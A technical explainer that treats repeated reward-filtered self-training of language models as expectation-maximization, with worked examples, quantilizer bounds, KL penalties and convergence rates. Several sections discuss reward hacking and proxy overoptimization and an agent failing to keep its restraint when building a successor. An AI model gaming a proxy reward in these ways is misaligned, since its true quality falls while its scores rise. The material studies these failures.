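# Repeated reward-filtered self-training as expectation-maximization

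## Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning in a loop

A language model can produce its own training data. It generates several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the answers that scored well. The fine-tuned model then generates the next batch. Names for this procedure include rejection-sampling fine-tuning and self-training with feedback. It is attractive mostly because it saves human effort. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that people find it easier to pick a good answer from several than to write one, and if a second model does the picking, the loop needs almost no human work. Mathematically, the loop is a form of expectation-maximization, an old statistical algorithm that alternates between two steps.

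### One round

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides a round into four stages. First, the trainer chooses a set of prompts and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The current model then generates several completions for each prompt, and the reward model scores them all. Finally, the trainer selects the best completions and runs supervised fine-tuning on them, using the same next-token training as for human-written examples.

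The selection stage can keep the best answers to each prompt or the best answers overall, and the second rule can also change which prompts the model trains on. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five answers that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five of all twenty gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where nothing scored above 0.6.

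A round can discard most of the answers it generates and use a lot of compute without improving the model. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) studies models that reorder lists of candidate items. In it, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 6,000 prompts. For each prompt, the filter kept only the first valid answer that put the correct item at the top, if there was one. This left 1,940 of the 48,000 answers, covering about a third of the prompts. No version of the model trained on them beat the starting model on the development set.

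The trainer can keep all the answers and give the better ones more weight, instead of dropping the worse ones. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares the two approaches on a model that generates text and images together. A threshold of 0.5 on an automatic quality score kept 204,181 of 357,300 samples, or 57.1%. Training on those samples with equal weight did worse on every reported benchmark than weighting samples by reward. The comparison covers only one threshold and one model, but the result is not very surprising, because a filter gives barely acceptable and excellent samples the same weight once they pass the threshold.

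In a loop, each round starts with the result of the previous one. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) calls the two halves of a round Generate and Improve, and scores a correct solution 1 and a wrong one 0. The latest model generates the answers, but each fine-tune starts again from the original model, so the model that writes the data need not be the one that learns from it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a recipe for a model that controls physical agents, also separates the two. A model that has already gone through reinforcement learning writes four answers per query, and the trainer uses the answers that pass a correctness threshold to retrain the clean pre-training checkpoint.

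### The terms, and four answers

A *policy* is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. The *base model*, π_0, is the model before the first round, and π_t is the policy after t rounds. Suppose that, for some prompt, π_0 gives answer A probability 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.09 and D 0.01.

The *reward* is the score an output receives, which here is 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. The base model's mean reward is 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.51. D has the highest reward, but the base model produces it least often.

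A round multiplies the probability of each output y by a non-negative *weight* w(y) and then rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π_1(y) = π_0(y) w(y) / Σ π_0(y′) w(y′)

If the weight equals the reward, D rises from 0.01 to 0.04 / 1.51, or about 0.026. A *filter* is a weight that is either 0 or 1. A filter that keeps answers with a reward of at least 2 removes A and leaves B, C and D in the same proportions to one another.

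Fine-tuning turns these target numbers into a model by raising the average log-probability that the model gives to its training answers. This average is highest when the model's distribution matches that of the training answers. *Exact fit* is the idealization that fine-tuning achieves this match, so that if 75% of the kept answers are B, the new model answers B exactly 75% of the time. In practice, sampling introduces error even before training begins. A batch of eight samples from the base model contains no D 92% of the time, which leaves the model no D answers to learn from.

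*KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far one distribution is from another. KL(π‖π_0) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_0(y)) over outputs drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The base model answers D with probability 0.01, so a policy that always answers D is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61 nats from it.

| | Base model | Weighted by reward | Kept if reward ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
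| A (reward 1) | 0.60 | 0.397 | 0 |
| B (reward 2) | 0.30 | 0.397 | 0.750 |
| C (reward 3) | 0.09 | 0.179 | 0.225 |
| D (reward 4) | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Mean reward | 1.51 | 1.83 | 2.28 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Largest increase in any probability | ×1 | ×2.65 | ×2.5 |

Both rounds in the table look mild, but their ranking differs between the last two rows. Weighting by reward barely changes the policy as measured by KL divergence, yet it multiplies the probability of D by more than filtering does. This can happen because KL divergence is an average, so an output that stays rare adds little to it.

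### Reasons for restraint

The reward is usually a *proxy* for what the trainer wants, and a proxy is least reliable at the highest scores. This is a reason to stop short of a policy that always answers D. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it is highest for the rare third output, which has the lowest quality.

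The base model in that example has an average quality of 0.74. A filter that drops only the second output raises the average to 0.88, because the bad third output is still rare after the remaining probabilities are rescaled. Fully maximizing the same reward produces only the third output, which lowers the average to 0.40.

Experiments have found this pattern too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known case, a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized a proxy for it. Gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then declined. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) rejects the square-root law for the best achievable gain, but proves that the reward after training gets further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and as the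 KL penalty weakens. In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general-knowledge questions, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scoring of a very large number of samples lowered accuracy.

Decline is not inevitable. A proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant still ranks outputs perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes, so picking the best of more samples does no harm on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The case for mild selection is that a trainer who sees only the proxy cannot tell which of these is happening.

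It also depends on the base model's behavior being familiar. The model's outputs resemble the human writing it learned from, and people have some experience of what it does. A limit on KL divergence keeps a policy close to that behavior. In the four-answer example, a policy within 0.10 nats of the base model can give D at most about 8% of the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of keeping the policy close to the base model, which is that the base model only imitates the people one might trust. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator has to give some probability to acts those people would never commit, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Suppose no person would ever answer D, but the base model gives D some probability. A policy identical to the base model then has a KL divergence of zero from the base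 model and an infinite one from the people. Closeness to the base model and the guarantee below are therefore only as useful as the base model itself.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor gave an exact rule for limited selection in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a base distribution by reward and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, provided the base distribution reflects what a human would probably do.

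In the four-answer example, C and D together make up the top tenth of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 answers C 90% of the time and D 10%, for a mean reward of 3.1. When the boundary falls inside an answer, that answer gets the remaining share. At q = 0.05, D gets 0.01/0.05 = 20% and C gets the other 80%. If several answers tie at the boundary, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed formula that splits the remainder among them in proportion to their base probabilities. One round of filtering at a quantile of the base model, with exact fit, produces a quantilizer. The filter in the table is an example with q = 0.4, because B, C and D hold 40% of the base probability.

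What Taylor proved about it takes two lines. No output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, since the rule only discards outputs and rescales the rest. So for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base model:

E_Q[cost] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[cost]

At q = 0.1, the ceiling on expected damage is ten times the base model's expected damage, and at q = 0.01 it is a hundred times. Suppose D does 100 units of damage and the other answers do none. The base model's expected damage is 1. It rises to 2.5 with q = 0.4 and to 10 with q = 0.1, so the bound is tight when the harmful outputs are among the top-scoring ones. The bound holds even if nobody knows how much damage is possible or which outputs cause it. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same ceiling earns a higher expected reward. A similar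 bound holds for weights in general, with 1/q replaced by the largest weight divided by the mean weight. For weighting by reward, this ratio is 4/1.51, the 2.65 in the table.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how far the reward can understate true performance. If the reward can understate performance without limit but overstate it only to a limited extent, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better worst case than quantilization. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

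Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, ranking human demonstrations by a faulty reward and training a network to copy the top fraction q. This is one round of the loop, with people supplying the samples. In the hopping-robot task, where the reward was for leaning forward, a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, quantilizing with q = 0.01 was clearly better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on a car-driving task and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

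### From one round to many

Taylor's bound covers a single selection from a fixed base distribution. MIRI listed repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the related concern that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor.

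Suppose each round of the loop trains a new model on the better half of the previous model's outputs. Expected cost can then at most double in each round. These bounds multiply, so the limit relative to the base model is a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, reaching 128 after seven rounds. D began with a probability of 1%, which can grow at most a hundredfold, so by the seventh round the bound no longer rules out a policy that always answers D.

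The loop may not reach an upper bound this high. Some filters have no effect after the first round, and a trainer can tie each round to the base model in ways that keep the factors from multiplying. This leaves open whether many mild rounds together produce a mild change.

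## How the loop becomes expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization, or EM, is a method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is missing. Dempster, Laird and Rubin gave it its name and general form in 1977. Suppose someone repeatedly picks one of two biased coins at random, flips it ten times and writes down the number of heads, but not which coin it was. The biases would be easy to estimate if the record showed which coin was used each time, and someone who knew the biases could make a good guess at the coin from the number of heads.

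EM starts with a guess and alternates between the two problems. Suppose the guess is that coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 40% of the time. A run with seven heads then came from coin 1 with probability 0.83. The expectation step, or *E-step*, credits 83% of that run to coin 1 and 17% to coin 2. The maximization step, or *M-step*, re-estimates each coin's bias from the runs credited to it. The two steps then repeat with the new biases. A pass through both steps never makes the recorded flips less probable under the model.

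When a model trains on its own answers, we know that some answer succeeded but not which one.

### Success as an observation

The derivation that Singh and colleagues give for language models begins by inventing a binary variable O for each prompt x and answer y. O = 1 means success, and its probability grows with the reward:

p(O=1 | x, y) = f(r(x, y)) / c

Here f is a non-negative function that never decreases, and c is a constant large enough to keep the fraction at or below 1. The value f(r) is the weight w of the previous section. Nobody ever observes O. The trainer pretends to have seen a success on each prompt and looks for the policy that makes this most probable. Under a policy π, the probability of success is an average over answers:

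p(O=1 | x) = Σ π(y|x) f(r(x, y)) / c

The aim is to raise the logarithm of this quantity. The sum runs over every possible text, so the trainer cannot compute it, and EM raises a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q over answers. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum turns it into an average under q, and the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). This gives

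log p(O=1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O=1 | x, y)] − KL(q‖π)

The first term on the right is larger when q puts more probability on answers that are likely to succeed, and the second term subtracts more when q is further from the policy. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the distribution of answers given success.

The E-step holds the policy at π_t and chooses the q that closes this gap. By Bayes' rule, it is

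q(y|x) = π_t(y|x) f(r(x, y)) / Z_t(x), with Z_t(x) = Σ π_t(y|x) f(r(x, y))

This is the reweighting formula for one round. In practice, the trainer samples from π_t and applies the weights to the samples. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, the E-step is a filter.

The M-step holds q fixed and chooses a new policy π to minimize the KL term, the only term that depends on π. This is equivalent to maximizing Σ q(y|x) log π(y|x), which is ordinary fine-tuning with each answer weighted by q(y|x). If the new policy fits q exactly, π_{t+1} = q.

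The bound equals the true log-probability of success after the E-step, and the M-step cannot lower the bound. Since the true value is never below the bound, it must end at least as high as it began. In the four-answer example, let f be the reward and c = 4. The base model succeeds with probability 1.51/4 = 0.378, whose log is −0.97. The M-step raises the bound to −0.88. The new policy's mean reward is 1.83, so its log-probability of success is −0.78, and the bound has risen about half as much as the true value.

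For this argument to hold, the M-step only has to produce a model that fits q at least as well as the old one did. The E-step must be exact, which a finite batch only approximates, and f must stay the same in every round. If a trainer raises the threshold after each round, f changes and each round improves a different quantity.

### Payoffs, robots and planning

The idea is older than language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had proposed in 1989. It sets each option's new probability to that option's share of the total payoff, which is the reward weighting in the four-answer example with f(r) = r. It was unclear why this worked, since the procedure does not follow a gradient and can change the parameters a great deal in one update. By mapping it onto EM, Dayan and Hinton showed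 circumstances in which the mean return is certain to rise.

The size of the rise follows from a proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021). When a single choice earns a single reward, one exact round raises the mean reward by the reward's variance divided by its mean. For the four answers, this is 0.49/1.51, or 0.32, which takes the mean from 1.51 to 1.83.

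The formula also shows that the strength of a round depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 to all four rewards leaves their variance unchanged but raises the mean to 101.51, so the gain shrinks to 0.005 and D goes from 1% to 1.02%. Štrupl and colleagues note this slowdown and credit Dayan and Hinton with noticing it earlier.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the method to robot arms. Their reward was the negative of a cost with no upper limit, so they could not make it positive by adding a constant. Instead, they used the weight τ·exp(−τr), where r must stand for the positive cost. Their policy drew each motor command from a Gaussian whose mean was a linear function of features of the robot's state. For such a policy, the M-step is a weighted linear regression with a closed-form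 solution, hence the name *reward-weighted regression*.

The number τ sets how sharply the weights distinguish good commands from bad ones. Peters and Schaal re-estimated it in every round as one over the weighted average cost, so as the robot improves and costs fall, τ rises and selection automatically becomes stricter. In a one-dimensional test, this adaptation made learning four times faster. A simulated arm with three joints learned commands almost identical to the calculated optimum in about two hours of real-time training. An arm with seven joints tracked its target almost as well after six hours, though its commands were further from the optimum.

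Tasks with many steps need a different construction because the return is a sum of rewards, while the probability of a series of observations is usually a product. Exponentiating the rewards would turn the sum into a product, but it would also change the objective. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, avoided this by imagining that the process stops at a random time T and gives a single yes-or-no reward then. The chance of a yes is proportional to the ordinary reward at that moment, and T has probability γ^T(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, the process has a 10% chance of stopping at each step. The overall probability of a yes is then exactly proportional to the expected discounted return, so EM maximizes the return itself.

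In this scheme the E-step evaluates the current policy, and the M-step multiplies the probability of each action by the reward expected to follow from it. Toussaint and colleagues point out that repeating the M-step with the same estimates leads to a policy that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is the update in policy iteration, a classical planning algorithm.

Earlier work assumed a known model of the environment. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, Vlassis and Toussaint (2009) dropped this assumption and estimated the E-step from sampled runs weighted by reward, much as a language-model trainer does. On a small test problem, the algorithm found the optimal policy in every trial with 50 runs per round, but often settled on a worse one with 10.

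### What the loop maximizes across prompts

On a single prompt the logarithm changes nothing, since whatever raises the log of the expected weight also raises the expected weight. With many prompts it does matter, because one set of parameters has to serve them all and an improvement on one prompt may cost something on another. If the trainer normalizes the weights within each prompt, as the formula for q requires, the loop maximizes

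the average over prompts of log E_π[f(r)]

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes E_π[r] averaged over prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E_π[r] is the probability p of a correct answer. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard prompt adds 0.69 to log p, as does raising it from 0.45 to 0.90 on an easier one. But the first change adds only 0.01 to E_π[r], while the second adds 0.45.

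*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on for every k. Maximizing expected reward keeps only the first term and drops the later ones, which give extra weight to rare successes.

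Implementations often leave out the normalization. Singh and colleagues' training objective multiplies each answer's log-probability by its reward and averages over the whole dataset, without dividing by Z_t(x). If the model answers one prompt correctly 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, then 100 samples of each will give about 90 training examples for the easy prompt and one for the hard prompt. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, unnormalized fine-tuning on correct answers pulls the policy toward the right target on every prompt, but weights each prompt in proportion to the model's current accuracy on it.

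They find a similar tilt in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that divides rewards by their standard deviation across the answers to a prompt. The pull in GRPO is √(p/(1−p)).

| Accuracy on the prompt | Normalized, exact | Normalized, 8 samples | Unnormalized | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

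The eight-sample column differs from the exact one because a prompt with no correct answer in the batch contributes nothing. A formula in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) implies that the average pull with N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is pass@N. Normalizing therefore helps hard prompts, but with small batches they still count less than easy ones.

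The unnormalized loop is still EM, but for a different objective. The model assumes that a single success occurred somewhere in the training set and that both its prompt and its answer are missing. The E-step then spreads probability over all prompt-answer pairs, which produces the pooled dataset. EM guarantees that the log of the average expected weight cannot fall. Here the log is taken after averaging over prompts, so this objective is maximized at the same point as the average itself. Peters and Schaal use this pooled version, normalizing over all samples together. The guarantee covers only average success, so the success rate on a particular hard prompt may drop.

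Opinions differ on how much the logarithm matters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods each maximize an increasing function of p. Rejection sampling maximizes log p, and GRPO maximizes roughly the arcsine of √p. If the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, all of these functions have the same optimum, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. They also doubt that "maximum likelihood" describes the log objective well when a prompt has many correct answers.

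Experiments suggest that the choice can matter a good deal before training reaches the optimum. On mathematics problems, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 20 times better efficiency than GRPO when a perfect checker picks from many sampled answers. Ramasubramanian and colleagues extend the log to graded rewards by averaging the log-probability of beating each possible threshold. Their method learned to navigate mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. Both results come from gradient training with constant resampling, so they are only indirect evidence about a loop of full refits. But Davis and Recht's equivalence holds at an optimum that real models rarely reach, and they accept that the training path to it may differ.

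### How f can change the best policy

The function f controls how strongly a round selects for reward, and it can also change which policy is best. Peters and Schaal wanted a transformation that preserved the optimal solution, and they assumed that any f would do so if it always gave higher rewards higher weights. This is true when each output has one fixed reward and the policy can put all its probability on the best output, but it can fail when the reward depends on chance. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.67. With the weight 3^r, the first has an average weight of 3 and the second 3.67, so the second action becomes optimal.

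The exponential weight exp(r), which Singh and colleagues associate with reward-weighted regression, can do the same. Compare a sure return of 1 with a gamble that pays 0 or 1.8 at even odds:

| | Sure return | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | 1 | 0 or 1.8 |
| Mean return | 1 | 0.9 |
| Possible weights, exp(return) | 2.72 | 1 or 6.05 |
| Mean weight | 2.72 | 3.52 |

Suppose the policy starts out choosing each option half the time. After one round with exponential weights, it gambles 56% of the time, whereas weighting by the return itself would have lowered the rate from 50% to 47%. With exponential weights, winning gambles get more than twice the weight of sure returns in the training set. The M-step can fit the policy's choice to gamble, but not the chance outcome that followed.

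Softer weights reduce the effect. With f(r) = exp(βr), the log of the expected weight, divided by β, is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times its variance, so a larger β favors riskier returns more. In this example, the weighting favors the gamble when β is above about 0.25 and the sure return when β is below that. Filters also transform the reward. A cutoff of 1.5 keeps only winning gambles, while a cutoff of 0.5 keeps every sure return and only half the gambles.

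For this reason, Štrupl and colleagues use only linear transformations, but the trainer must then know a lower bound on the reward to make every weight positive.

If a fixed checker always gives the same answer the same score, there is no gamble of this kind within a prompt. Noisy judge scores create one, as do agent results that depend on events outside the agent's control. A similar gamble can appear across prompts when the model has to adopt a single habit for all of them, and whether exponential weighting favors the gamble then depends on how the weights are normalized. For example, one habit might earn 1 on every prompt, and another 1.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Pooled exponential weights favor the second habit, again by 3.52 to 2.72. Weights normalized within each prompt favor the first, because the log cancels the exponential and leaves the average reward, 1 against 0.9.

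### One round and one policy-gradient step

Policy-gradient methods optimize expected reward directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, samples some answers, changes the parameters slightly so that each answer becomes more probable in proportion to its reward, then discards the samples and draws new ones from the changed model. A round of EM instead keeps one batch from π_t and fits a model to it completely.

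The two begin in the same direction. At the moment fine-tuning starts from π_t, the gradient of the unnormalized M-step objective is

E_{π_t}[f(r) ∇ log π] = ∇ E_π[f(r)], evaluated at π = π_t

The right-hand side is the policy gradient for the reward f(r), so the first small step of fine-tuning on freshly sampled, weighted answers is a REINFORCE step.

After that step, the two methods differ. The EM round keeps fitting the old batch and, if the fit is exact, stops at q. If the weights equal the rewards, D ends at 2.6% no matter how long the fine-tuning lasts. REINFORCE draws new samples, so answers that have become more common also get more reinforcement, and without a constraint it moves toward a policy that always answers D. How far it moves depends on the size and number of its steps, whereas the weights limit how far one EM round can move the policy.

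Policy gradient and EM also favor different answers along the way. In a model that is just a table with one adjustable score per answer, and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a policy-gradient step of size 1 multiplies the probability of B by 1.28, C by 1.27 and D by only 1.14. D gains less because a rare answer has little influence on the gradient. The EM round multiplies B by 1.32, C by 1.99 and D by 2.65. A full refit therefore raises the probability of rare, high-scoring answers much more, as long as the batch contains any.

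One practical argument for EM is that it separates data collection from training. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to scale, because continual sampling takes a lot of compute for very large models. Some methods fall between EM and policy gradients. Iterative maximum likelihood, for example, runs the E-step and M-step on one small batch at a time, and Singh and colleagues warn that it can move the policy far from the pretrained model.

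A loop of full refits also resamples, but less often. The 2.6% limit on D holds for the first round, but a second round with the same weights raises D to 5.8%.

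## What repeating the exact update converges to

One formula gives the policy after any number of rounds if each round reweights the latest policy with the same weights and fits the result exactly.

Every round multiplies each probability by w(y) and rescales. Rescaling divides every output by the same number, so it can wait until the end. After t rounds,

π_t(y) = π_0(y) w(y)^t / Σ π_0(y′) w(y′)^t

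If the weights change between rounds, the product of all the rounds' weights replaces w^t. Repeating the same 0/1 filter has no effect after the first round, because raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it.

The rescaling cancels when the formula compares two outputs a and b:

π_t(a) / π_t(b) = [π_0(a) / π_0(b)] · [w(a) / w(b)]^t

After t rounds, this ratio equals the base model's ratio multiplied t times by the ratio of the weights. The base model makes D one-ninth as likely as C. Each round of reward weighting multiplies that ratio by 4/3, so D becomes more likely than C in the eighth round.

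| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 2.99 | 1.56 |
| 10 | <0.001 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 3.63 | 3.09 |
| 20 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 3.97 | 4.42 |

The policy converges to always answering D, which puts it 4.61 nats from the base model. The probabilities of the middle answers, B and C, rise and then fall, because an answer gains probability in a round only if its weight is above the current mean weight. B gains until the mean reward passes 2, which happens in the second round, and C peaks at 52% after six rounds.

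The mean weight itself never falls. Call it M_t. The next policy is π_t·w/M_t, so the next mean is the average of w² under π_t, divided by M_t. The average of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives

M_{t+1} = M_t + Var_t(w) / M_t

The one-round gain from the previous section applies in every round. The mean stops rising only when all the outputs that still have probability share the same weight. The gains don't always shrink from one round to the next. In the example, they are 0.32, 0.36, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.21 over the first five rounds. The second gain is larger than the first because the first round spreads probability more evenly over the answers, which raises the variance. A small gain can mean that the loop is nearly finished or that the best answers are still too rare to affect the average.

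### How many rounds it takes

Let p be the best output's probability under the base model, and let w_1 and w_2 be the highest and second-highest weights. Every other output has a weight of at most w_2, so after t rounds the odds against the best output are at most

[(1 − p) / p] · (w_2 / w_1)^t

The best output is therefore guaranteed to hold at least half the probability once t reaches ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(w_1/w_2). This bound is 16 rounds for D, but D reaches half in only nine because most of the competing probability starts on A and B, which shrink faster than C. The table gives the bound for other cases.

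| Base probability of the best output | w_1/w_2 = 2 | w_1/w_2 = 4/3 | w_1/w_2 = 1.1 | w_1/w_2 = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 16 | 49 | 462 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 33 | 97 | 926 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 49 | 145 | 1,389 |

Rarity delays the best output only a little. With a weight ratio of 4/3, making it a hundred times rarer adds about 16 rounds. A runner-up with nearly the same weight delays it much more. Once the best output dominates, the remaining probability is multiplied by about w_2/w_1 each round, which for D means it falls by about a quarter.

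Adding 100 to all four rewards slows the loop but doesn't change its limit. The ratio of D's weight to C's falls from 4/3 to 104/103, so D takes 228 rounds to overtake C instead of eight. Exponential weights avoid this slowdown because adding a constant to the reward multiplies every weight by the same factor.

### The number of rounds as a temperature

Reinforcement learning on language models often maximizes reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

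E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_0)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. It adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β [ln(π(y)/π_0(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives a policy proportional to π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is also the result of one exact round with the weight exp(r(y)/β). By the formula above, t such rounds give a policy proportional to π_0(y) exp(t·r(y)/β), the same policy that a single optimization with a penalty of β/t would give.

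β acts like a temperature in physics. At high values the policy stays close to the base model, and as β approaches zero it concentrates on the highest reward. Each further round lowers the effective temperature, even though the trainer never changes β.

With β = 10, which is very mild for the four answers, the first round raises D from 1% to 1.3% and moves the policy 0.0026 nats. After ten rounds, D is at 8.8%, the same as after one round with β = 1. After fifty rounds, D is at 94% and the policy is 4.25 nats from the base model, yet the KL divergences between successive policies add up to only about 0.12 nats. Doubling both β and the number of rounds would roughly halve that sum and lead to the same final policy. Limiting how far each round can move the policy therefore does very little to limit how far the loop can take it from the base model.

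The equivalence covers every positive weight w, because w = exp(ln w). Weighting by the reward r for t rounds gives the best policy for ln r with β = 1/t. Taking the logarithm shrinks the gap between C and D from 1 to 0.29, so D needs ten rounds to reach 65% with weight r, but three with weight exp(r).

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a related argument about methods that maximize expected reward. It attributes a policy's collapse onto a few outcomes to the objective itself, rather than to the usual explanations of weak regularization or too little exploration. The exact loop shows this effect, since the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs a and b changes by the same amount, ln(w(a)/w(b)), in every round and so grows in magnitude without limit unless the weights are equal.

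In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence on a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They trained it with policy gradients and a KL penalty, and in some runs they periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the current model, which starts a new round. One run used β = 0.06 without resets and another used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, so the formula predicts that the second run's policy will match the first's after five rounds. Around that point, the two runs scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges.

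Identical policies would have matched on both scores, so training had produced different policies. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets settles the model in flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Lowering β on a schedule designed to have the same optimum at each stage closed only part of the gap. Resets did not always help. On the summarization task, they raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% but lowered another's slightly, from 82.5% to 82.0%. On a second dataset, an ordinary KL penalty beat resets for the two larger of three models.

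The equivalence also requires a model that can represent the target exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the penalized policy gradient reduces KL(π‖target), whereas fine-tuning on weighted samples reduces KL(target‖π). Both divergences are zero at the same policy, but if the model cannot represent that policy, the two methods can settle on different approximations. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the penalized method then tends toward narrow policies. When comparing two policies, it weights their difference in reward by 1/β and their difference in distance from the base model by 1. For example, a policy that always answers D is 2.20 nats farther from the base model than one that always answers C, and earns one more unit of reward. If limited to these two policies,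 the penalized method would choose C at β = 1 and D at any β below 0.455.

### When later choices affect the value of earlier ones

The formula assumes that an output's weight never changes. But in a task with several decisions, the value of an early action depends on what the policy does next, so the weights change as the policy improves. General EM theory does not determine where such a loop ends, because EM can stop anywhere the gradient is zero, which could be a local optimum or a saddle point.

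Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression nevertheless reaches the global optimum under exact fit. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions the policy takes in s. One round gives

π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) · Q_n(s, a) / V_n(s)

This is the usual reweighting, with Q as the weight and V as the mean weight.

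The proof first shows that no round makes the policy worse. If the agent uses the new policy for one decision and then returns to the old one, its expected return rises by the variance of Q across actions, divided by V. This amount is never negative. Using the new policy for later decisions too never lowers the return. The values therefore never decrease from round to round, and since rewards are bounded, they converge.

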